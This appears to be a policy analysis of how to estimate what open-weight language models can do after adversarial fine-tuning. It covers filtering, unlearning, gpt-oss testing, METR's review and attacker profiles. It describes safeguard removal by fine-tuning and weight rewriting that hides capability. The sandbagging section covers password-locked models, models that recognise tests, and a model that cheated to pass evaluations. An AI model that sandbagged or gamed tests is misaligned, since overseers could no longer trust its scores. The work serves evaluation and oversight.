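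Filtering whole documents also throws away harmless text. Rathi and Radford instead hid individual words and phrases. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too weak to have dangerous capabilities. They measured the effect by using compute-equivalent gain in reverse. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation.

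The filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions. Their scores dropped slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. They were also easier to train to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained with hidden words refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones, but the model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

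### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a model after training. It would suit developers better than filtering, because they could remove a dangerous capability after a test revealed it, without repeating the pretraining. In November 2026, Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, tested several methods and found none that could remove a capability, survive an attack and leave neighbouring skills intact.

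In one experiment, Proud and Fram tried to make a model with 8 billion parameters forget the programming language Perl but keep its ability in Python and in Bash, the language of the Unix command line. When they edited every layer, the model's Perl ability fell slowly at first and then abruptly. In one run, the share of Perl problems it could solve dropped from 46 to 11 percent within six training steps. That left hardly any room to stop before other skills suffered, and Bash often failed before Perl did. Editing a single layer was gentler, and in all five runs they could stop with Perl impaired and the other languages within the limits set for them. But all five models recovered at least half of the lost ability after training on eight examples.

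These were harmless skills in fairly small models, so the results may not carry over to weapons knowledge in a large one, but they agree with earlier work on hazardous knowledge. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading unlearning methods, which suggests the methods had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

In tamper-resistant training, the developer tries to make the weights hard to retrain, usually by simulating attacks during training and adjusting the weights until those attacks make little progress. Ideally, removing the safeguard would take an attacker about as much effort as training the model again. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that two prominent versions have failed against simple variations of the attacks they were built to resist.

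Defences often protect only against the attack their designers had in mind. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing even when someone deletes the refusal direction. Under that attack, these models still refused at least 89 percent of the time, while models with plain refusal training never refused. But eight steps of ordinary fine-tuning broke both kinds of model.

### How the methods compare

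O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen filtering by also training on deliberately false documents about biological threats. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because text resembling biology helped them guess. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a different addition. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this suppression with the other methods on models trained from scratch, again using medicine as the stand-in.

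The table gives their results for models with about 1 billion parameters. The error columns show how much worse each model was, before any attack, than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers. The last column shows how many tokens of medical papers it then took for the model to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered one.

| Method | Added error, medical questions | Added error, biology questions | Medical tokens needed to catch up |
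|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

The unlearned model scored lowest on medicine at release, but it needed only about one-fourteenth as much fine-tuning to catch up as the suppressed model did. A regulator who ranked the models by their scores at release would therefore have wrongly judged it the safest. Unlearning also did the most damage to the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject that the developer would want to keep.

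Suppression was also harder to undo in larger models. Undoing it took 3 times as much fine-tuning as undoing filtering alone in a model with 113 million parameters, and 20 times as much in the model with 1 billion. Over the same range, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering alone fell from 130,000 to 100,000.

Even 2.09 million tokens is very little, about 0.01 percent of the tokens used to pretrain the model. Fine-tuning on them takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which an H100 could do in less than half a minute. So few tokens are enough partly because matching another model's average error on medical papers is a modest goal, part of which is probably just learning how such papers are written. Answering medical questions is harder. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack for about eight times as long, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one.

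The choice of goal probably also explains much of the difference between this experiment, in which filtered models caught up after 100,000 tokens, and *Deep Ignorance*, in which they resisted 305 million. The two studies defined success differently, though they also differed in subjects, model sizes and filters. Because earlier studies had used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and scores, *TamperBench* (2026) applies a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models. Until developers use a shared test like this, a claim that one safeguard is ten times stronger than another means little unless the same study measured both.

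### Doubts about filtering

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether filtering makes a model resistant to tampering at all. Many different sets of weights can give identical outputs but respond differently to further training. The researchers changed the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing their outputs, which took little compute and no new data, and then fine-tuned the models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps.

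| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, weights rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once testers allow for such changes. The result on the training questions supports this conclusion, but a model can memorize those questions. New questions are a better measure of knowledge, and on those, rewriting the weights closed about 60 percent of the gap. Three runs per model are too few to show whether the rest of the gap is real, because results varied by several points from run to run. The attack was also much shorter than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*, and it used quiz questions, while that study used scientific papers.

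The same trick can also slow a model's learning, which should worry a regulator more. When Rosati and colleagues rewrote the unfiltered model's weights this way, it needed 225 steps instead of 125 to reach 60 percent on the training questions. Its final score on new questions was 42.7 percent, below that of the filtered model as published, even though it had lost none of its knowledge. A developer could use this to make a dangerous model look resistant in a test that always trains in the same way, so testers would have to vary how they train the model.

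Another limit of filtering is that the model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and paired each with the summary of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given these summaries. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using them, and a model with both protections withstood more kinds of attack than a model with only one. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

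O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right document can read it without help from a model. That is fair for a single fact but weaker for a plan with many steps, where the model may help by combining a dozen papers and explaining how they fit together. A filtered model with strong general reasoning might do this well, but the models in *Deep Ignorance* were too weak to show whether it could.

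Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works best when developers remove an entire field of science or engineering. It has worked less well on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can show without special knowledge. They also report that a filter had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Outsiders can't easily tell why one filter works and another fails, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how.

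Cyberattack may be the hardest case, because finding and exploiting a flaw in a program takes much of the same knowledge as finding and fixing one. A developer who filtered out that knowledge would probably also lose the model's ability to find and fix flaws.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in separate modules, which the developer can switch off. A company could keep the modules for trusted customers and publish the weights without them. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had roughly the same effect as filtering the corresponding data out of the training set. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not tested the method at the scale of its leading models or applied it to any version of Claude. It also warns that some capabilities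 with both good and bad uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### What a ceiling rule would reward

A test of the most a model can do after fine-tuning would give about the same result for a model that refuses every dangerous request as for one that refuses none, if both had learned the same things. Any realistic fine-tuning budget is enough to remove refusals. On present evidence, unlearning and tamper-resistant training would change the result little more, since a few examples or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning have usually been enough to undo them.

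This is the right result for a rule about determined attackers, but refusals still stop people with a harmful impulse and no technical skill, at least until someone publishes a modified version of the model. A government that wanted developers to keep training models to refuse would need a separate requirement, because a ceiling rule would give them no reason to do so.

Whether a developer gets credit for filtering training data depends on how much fine-tuning computation the rule assumes. Fine-tuning below about 10²³ FLOP is hard to police, so a ceiling test should assume at least that much. The attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 8,000 times less. With 10²³ FLOP, an attacker could train the paper's 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch four times on unfiltered web text, so filtering would not lower the ceiling for a model that small. It could lower the ceiling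 for gpt-oss-120b, where 10²³ FLOP is about 2 percent of the original training computation, but no public experiment has tested an attack with that much computation on a filtered model of that size.

Filtering a model's training data mainly forces an attacker to obtain the missing material. If a regulator gives its testers a complete set of expert documents, a filtered model may soon look as dangerous as an unfiltered one. If the testers must gather the documents themselves on a fixed budget, the filtered model may stay below the threshold. A fairer test would give them whatever a capable group could find or buy, and let the model consult those documents as well as train on them. The rule would then credit a developer for leaving out scarce knowledge, but not for leaving out what anyone can look up.

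Developers would respond to such a rule by filtering more of their training data. They would have to decide what to filter before pretraining, and a mistake would waste an entire training run. In biology, they could probably comply with a tolerable loss of virus knowledge that researchers would have liked to use. They have no comparable option for cyberattack so far. A developer whose model exceeded the cyber threshold might have to keep the weights private or release a weaker model.

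## How is the ceiling estimated before a release?

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer that filters its training data still has to check whether the filter worked. Testers take the role of an attacker and fine-tune the model as well as they can within a budget. They use their best score as the estimate, which is only a lower bound on the ceiling.

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is the fullest published example. Broken into steps, the procedure looks like this:

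1. Choose a domain and a specific threat within it, such as a novice making a known biological weapon.
2. Choose the attacker who would adapt the model, which fixes the adaptation budget.
3. Fine-tune the model adversarially, first to remove its refusals and then to improve it in the chosen domain.
4. Add the tools that the attacker would have, such as a web browser or a command line.
5. Measure the result on tests that stand in for the real threat.
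6. Compare the scores with a threshold and with other models.

The first two steps involve no training at all, but they can change the answer more than anything that follows.

### Choosing the threat and the attacker

Researchers must define "non-expert" and "weapon" before they can test whether a model "helps non-experts make weapons". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines these terms for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for participants, and considers only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. Another study could define the weapons differently.

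*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes profiling attackers by six attributes, each with four or five levels: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Zhang based the levels for money on what attackers have spent in the past, adjusted for inflation. The last column below converts each budget into training computation at $3 per chip-hour, assuming the attacker spends the whole budget on chips.

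| Budget | Past operation of that size | Most training it could buy, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British member of parliament, 2010 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted bombing of German trains, 2006 | 6 × 10²² |
| $50,000 to $1 million | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| $1 million to $10 million | Ransomware campaigns by the Conti group | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
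| Over $10 million | Sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo | No fixed limit |

Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million, more than a thousand times as much. A regulator who considered only groups like those in the study would set the fine-tuning budget below 10²³ FLOP, and so leave out fine-tuning that no government could prevent.

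OpenAI's assumed attacker, with a seven-figure computing budget, belongs in the fourth row. That row covers a wide range. One million dollars buys about a quarter of the computation used to train gpt-oss-120b, and about $4.2 million buys all of it. At the upper end, OpenAI's assumption that the attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch would hold only if the attacker lacked the skill or data.

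An attacker's skill can matter more than their money. Zhang gives two sample profiles. One is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone in a shared university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and spends several months on the plan. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, some skill with AI and less than a week. Neither has the expertise to change a model's weights, so a tester who took either profile literally would never fine-tune the model.

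Attackers who can't fine-tune a model themselves could still download a version that somebody else has modified, a route that Tse and colleagues warn about. I think a ceiling test therefore needs to consider two attackers. The fine-tuning budget should be based on the stronger attacker, who modifies the weights, and the choice of what to measure should be based on the weaker one, who uses the modified model.

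 OpenAI's study did roughly this, with an expert team doing the fine-tuning and a threshold that concerns novices.

The weaker attacker's profile also affects how testers run the tests. Zhang suggests giving the model hints on any step the assumed attacker could manage alone, since the model's failure there would not stop a real attack. The number of attempts should fit the profile too. Five attempts may be realistic for someone short of time and money, while a patient group could make a hundred.

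Few developers describe the attacker in this much detail. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve companies. Magic, a coding start-up, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. Two companies can therefore report testing for the same risk while assuming very different attackers.

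### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues asked how gpt-oss compared with existing models and whether it would advance what was possible in biology or cybersecurity. They also asked how much its scores could improve with better elicitation, and how easily outsiders could achieve the same improvement after release.

The researchers measured the answers against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches the framework's "High" level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High but was treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The framework also covers AI systems that improve themselves, but the researchers left this category out because gpt-oss was far from High in it and a modest amount of fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

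The team trained a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability.

For biology, the researchers then trained the model to answer questions while searching the web. The training material included public and internal biology questions, browsing tasks from an earlier OpenAI product, and laboratory protocols with errors inserted by o3 for the model to find. They created the protocol exercises because the model had trailed human experts most in this area in early experiments.

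They used four main tests to compare the fine-tuned model with o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests, to approximate what someone could get from o3 by evading its safeguards.

| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
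| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished protocols written by scientists | Set by 12 PhD biologists | Lower | Clearly higher |

The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response but was worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. Most of its improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not help.

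SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. The fine-tuned gpt-oss model did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. This is less reassuring than the results of OpenAI's own tests, which put gpt-oss below o3.

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a command line and a browser, but the team blocked websites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test, along with five simulated computer networks that the model had to attack in several steps.

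This training achieved very little. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions by a stronger model and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

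Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, it did not try the browser on 74 percent of attempts and found useful information by browsing on only 4 percent. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising ideas, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such general skills.

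An attacker can also try again. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws might be able to try that many times, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

Every model scored zero on the simulated networks. This indicates that they lacked skills an autonomous attack would need, but the scores are hard to use because they don't show how close any model came to success. The test does meet the first of three criteria that *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists for a good cyber measure: current models do not already score near the top, other groups have replicated it, and it bears directly on the risk.

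OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance it. In cybersecurity, all the models it had tested were well below the High threshold. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open-weight models was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI fine-tuned only its own model. The gap between gpt-oss and its competitors would probably have been smaller if OpenAI had fine-tuned those too. The comparison with the High threshold was less direct. In biology, it relied on OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below High and on gpt-oss scoring no better than o3 overall. Readers have no published cut-off against which to check the judgement about o3.

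### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and published its account in October 2025. It saw an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days.

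METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent, two of which concerned ProtocolQA. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests in use at the time, so the ProtocolQA result might determine whether a model counted as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version because an earlier version had overestimated performance. METR also asked for training data that more closely resembled the test, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors.

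Three other urgent requests were for a clearer description of the assumed attacker, figures showing how scores changed when the model used more computation to answer, and data separating tasks the model refused from tasks it could not do. METR considers all three implemented, although OpenAI supplied the computation figures for only part of the testing.

The sixth request was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and OpenAI only partly addressed it. The company said it weighs test results together with threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The partly addressed request may account for the difference.

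METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. OpenAI asked it to judge whether the reasons for the thresholds were clear, not whether they were sound. The review also left out actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights, which could raise the ceiling for everyone.

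The review was a limited check on OpenAI, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft study and the final version. Even so, the review improved the test in ways outsiders can see, and it identified the missing threshold as the main remaining problem.

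### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

In a November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues turn this kind of test into general guidance for developers of frontier open-weight models. They judge a model's capability by what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, and they consider testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before release. They say testers should have full access to the weights and the model's internal activity, and should also try other changes, such as merging the model with another or training a second model on its answers.

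The framework sorts actors into four tiers, from ordinary users to teams with a developer's resources. The tiers matter most in combination, because publishing the weights exposes the model to all four at once. Tse and colleagues would therefore treat an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower capability than a closed one.

If testers score the model as shipped, a lower threshold for releasing its weights makes sense because fine-tuning could raise the score later. If they have already fine-tuned it, the score includes some of that increase, and lowering the threshold by the full amount would count the same danger twice. The developer's inability to monitor or cut off users could still justify some reduction.

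The threshold in this framework is not a single number. It depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can absorb the harm. Improved screening of DNA orders, for instance, could make a given level of biological capability more tolerable. The assessment then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, provided that the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions.
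- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages, for example by starting with approved researchers.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release.

The amount of testing a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. Developers should test again after a material change to the training data, later training, tools or form of release.

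The framework covers more of what a developer should consider than the gpt-oss study does, but it is less precise about how to estimate the ceiling. It describes its top tier in words, without a budget in dollars or FLOP. It relies on holistic judgement, so two developers could follow it, choose different budgets and place the same model in different zones.

Z.AI's own models show how much a top-tier team can add. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026), but Z.AI reported that it scored 50 percent higher on the company's internal coding test and was better at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company credits the improvement to later training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.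 OpenAI did broadly the same with gpt-oss, to little effect.

GLM-5.2 was already open-weight, so another company with similar resources could presumably have made some of the same gains. Its ceiling for such a company was therefore probably well above its score at release. The contrast with gpt-oss may come from the amount of training, the quality of the practice tasks or the models themselves. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's result is poor evidence that cyber training adds little to open-weight models in general.

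### Which developers have published such tests?

Casper and colleagues wrote in their 2026 review that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, each from a different organisation. For nine of them, including Google's Gemma 3, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano and Z.AI's GLM-4.5, the documentation did not mention tests that involved tampering with the weights. Developers may run tests without publishing them, so these findings cover only what developers disclosed.

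Thinking Machines has since run a partial test on Inkling, which covered the removal of refusals but not training in a dangerous domain.

Meta chose not to include adversarial fine-tuning when it assessed Code World Model, a coding model with 32 billion parameters. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the company assumed a malicious user with no expertise in developing language models. Meta compared the model as shipped with three other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 hacking challenges, and the others solved between 7 and 11. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningful risk, and said it intended to explore malicious fine-tuning in future evaluations.

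The assumption about the user leaves out experts who could modify the model for others. Meta also noticed that gpt-oss sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a challenge, perhaps because of its safety training. Fine-tuning might have raised both models' scores, but comparing the shipped versions cannot show by how much.

Meta's later *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers chemical, biological and cyber risks, but Meta offers the model through its own assistant and a paid or developer interface, so it keeps control of access.

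OpenAI has also published gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes safety tests of the models in ordinary conversation, a use OpenAI does not intend but cannot prevent. The models are fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so a sound estimate of gpt-oss's ceiling should already cover them if it assumed a budget large enough for both OpenAI's extra training and any further fine-tuning by an attacker.

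The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32 percent on a test of developing software exploits, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 out of 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

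The institutes do not mention any fine-tuning. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably lowered its scores very little, but the tests do not show what training in cyberattack would have added. The institutes also ran only a selection of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Moonshot has since published the weights and a technical report, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

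Z.AI was more cautious than most with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 while selected security partners evaluated the model (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged access, but their description of it does not mention adversarial fine-tuning, which they call necessary in their own framework.

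Reflection AI, the company where Proud and Fram studied unlearning, released its first open-weight model, Beam, on 16 October 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes tests for biological, chemical and cyber risks, and testing by the security companies Gray Swan and Irregular. None of the report's evaluation sections is devoted to adversarial fine-tuning. The main safety figure in its summary, that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, describes the model before anyone changes it. FutureSearch reports that Beam ranked tenth among open-weight models on a general capability index, so the framework by Tse and colleagues might require only a simplified evaluation.

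| Model | Developer | Adversarial fine-tuning in the published accounts |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Refusals removed, then training in biology and cybersecurity |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | Refusals removed |
| Code World Model | Meta | Deliberately left out |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | None in the joint government assessment |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.AI | None in the accounts of the two-week evaluation |
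| Beam | Reflection AI | No evaluation section devoted to it |

Outside testers could fill some of these gaps, but only if they can fine-tune the model before its release. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which left at most 11 days for outside testing. Testers can use a hosted service to test the model as shipped, but to estimate the ceiling they would need a copy of the weights or a service that let them fine-tune the model, and enough time to do the training.

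## How wrong can the estimate be, and how long does it hold?

Testers estimate the ceiling by trying adaptations and keeping the best score. One fine-tune that scores above the threshold is enough to prove that a model is dangerous, but no number of failed attempts can prove that it is safe, because somebody else may succeed later, perhaps with a method invented after the testing ended. A developer cannot recall published weights, so the estimate has to hold for as long as people keep copies.

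### A lower bound with a date

Suppose testers try ten adaptations within the budget and the best one scores 52. The ceiling is then at least 52, but an eleventh adaptation might have scored 58.

The ceiling also changes with time, because adaptations get cheaper. Part of the cost of an adaptation is working out how to do it, and that part almost disappears once someone publishes the method. Deleting a model's refusals, for example, took a research team the first time and now takes a downloaded tool. If cost(a, t) is what adaptation a costs at date t, the ceiling becomes

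C(θ, d, B, t) = the maximum of S(a(θ), d) over all adaptations a with cost(a, t) ≤ B

A law that bans releasing weights if "any plausible fine-tune" could make them dangerous specifies neither the budget B nor the date t. One tester might assume $10,000 and today's methods, and another $1 million and the methods of 2030. They could agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions about the same weights.

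### Too little search

Far more people can look for a dangerous adaptation after a release than before it. Suppose one in 50 training recipes would push a model over the threshold. Testers who pick 20 recipes at random would miss all the dangerous ones about 67 percent of the time (0.98²⁰). If outsiders then try 500 at random, the chance that they find no dangerous recipe is about 1 in 24,000. Real testers choose better than at random, but so do some outsiders.

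Deadlines also limit the search. In its review of the gpt-oss study, METR could suggest only what OpenAI was able to do in 14 business days. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of METR's seven suggestions for better elicitation and two of its six for further tests. Without trying the others, nobody can know whether they would have changed the results.

Z.AI's recent models give an idea of how much a search could miss. The company released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model and more post-training. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the new model scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of turning real software flaws into working attacks, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2. On ExploitGym, a similar test with 869 tasks, the number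 solved with two hours allowed for each rose from 29 to 105.

If testers had fine-tuned GLM-5.2 in June and found nothing better than 24.4, they would have missed a 30-point gain that Z.AI announced two months later. Z.AI itself wrote in the model card that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The comparison isn't exact, because Z.AI knows its own model better than any outsider, and an outsider would have started from the published GLM-5.2, which already had some post-training. The model card also doesn't give the cost of the extra training, so we don't know what budget the gain required.

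### Tests that stand in for harm

The score can mislead even if the testers find the best adaptation. Differences between testers seem to add little error, at least on ExploitBench, where Z.AI's model card gives Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 and CAISI measured 32 percent. But the test has only 41 tasks, so two more complete successes would add almost 5 points.

The conditions of a test matter more. Z.AI gave its models no web tools on ExploitBench and limited them to 300 rounds of interaction, while an attacker would have the web and could keep going. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks with six hours for each, about a quarter more than with two hours. An adaptation budget should therefore cover the computation for running the model as well as training it.

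A high score can also overstate how much harm a model could do. The CyberGym test measures how well a model finds known flaws in software, but an attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack. Z.AI reports that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher on CyberGym than the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but more than 20 points lower than either on ExploitBench. A regulator who looked only at CyberGym would have ranked GLM-5.3 as the most dangerous of the three.

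Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. When the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the model cheated to get some of its correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Testers who keep the best of 50 noisy scores will also tend to keep one inflated by luck. The best score is a lower bound on the ceiling only if it reflects the model's real ability, so testers should run the winning version again on fresh tasks.

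### Models that hide what they can do

A model can also score badly because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer might train it to do so to pass a test. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions from inspectors. A model might also hold back for its own reasons if it recognises that it is being tested, and Tse and colleagues warn that leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

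Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could recover hidden ability by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. One model with 7 billion parameters, for instance, wrote code like a model with 1 billion unless the prompt contained the password. The researchers then fine-tuned these models without using the password.

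This usually worked. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one gives the model little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

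The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model did better than the weaker model but fell short of its full performance, however many demonstrations it saw. Reinforcement learning could often make up for poor demonstrations, as long as they were not too poor and the researchers could recognise a good answer.

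Testers of dangerous capabilities may have this trouble with data. Few people can write correct demonstrations of a step in making a weapon, and testers have good reasons not to collect them. If the model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert, no one can write them. In biology, testers might need a laboratory to grade the model's attempts.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team produced five models, two of which hid ability behind a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two without training the models, and judged only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune, it judged two correctly, which was still worse than guessing.

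But a ceiling test only has to measure what models score after training, not identify which ones cheat, and the results were much better for measuring scores. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in both locked models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, which misled the second team, but a ceiling test should count those improvements.

Training the models not to refuse did not bring back the hidden ability, and neither did training them on tasks where they were not underperforming. The 2024 study's finding that unlocking spread from one task to another may therefore be too optimistic for models deliberately trained to underperform on particular tests. A test that only removes refusals, such as the one Thinking Machines ran on Inkling, would probably miss ability hidden in this way.

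Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that holds back because of its own goals. Their tasks also had clear right answers, unlike much of planning an attack. If a developer released a locked model, anyone who learned the password could use its full ability without fine-tuning.

### Why the ceiling rises after release

Suppose the testers measured the ceiling perfectly on the day of release. It would still rise, although the published weights would not change.

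Better training methods are one reason an estimate can become outdated. After Z.AI announced that post-training alone had more than doubled its model's scores on attack tests, other companies knew the approach was worth trying on models already public.

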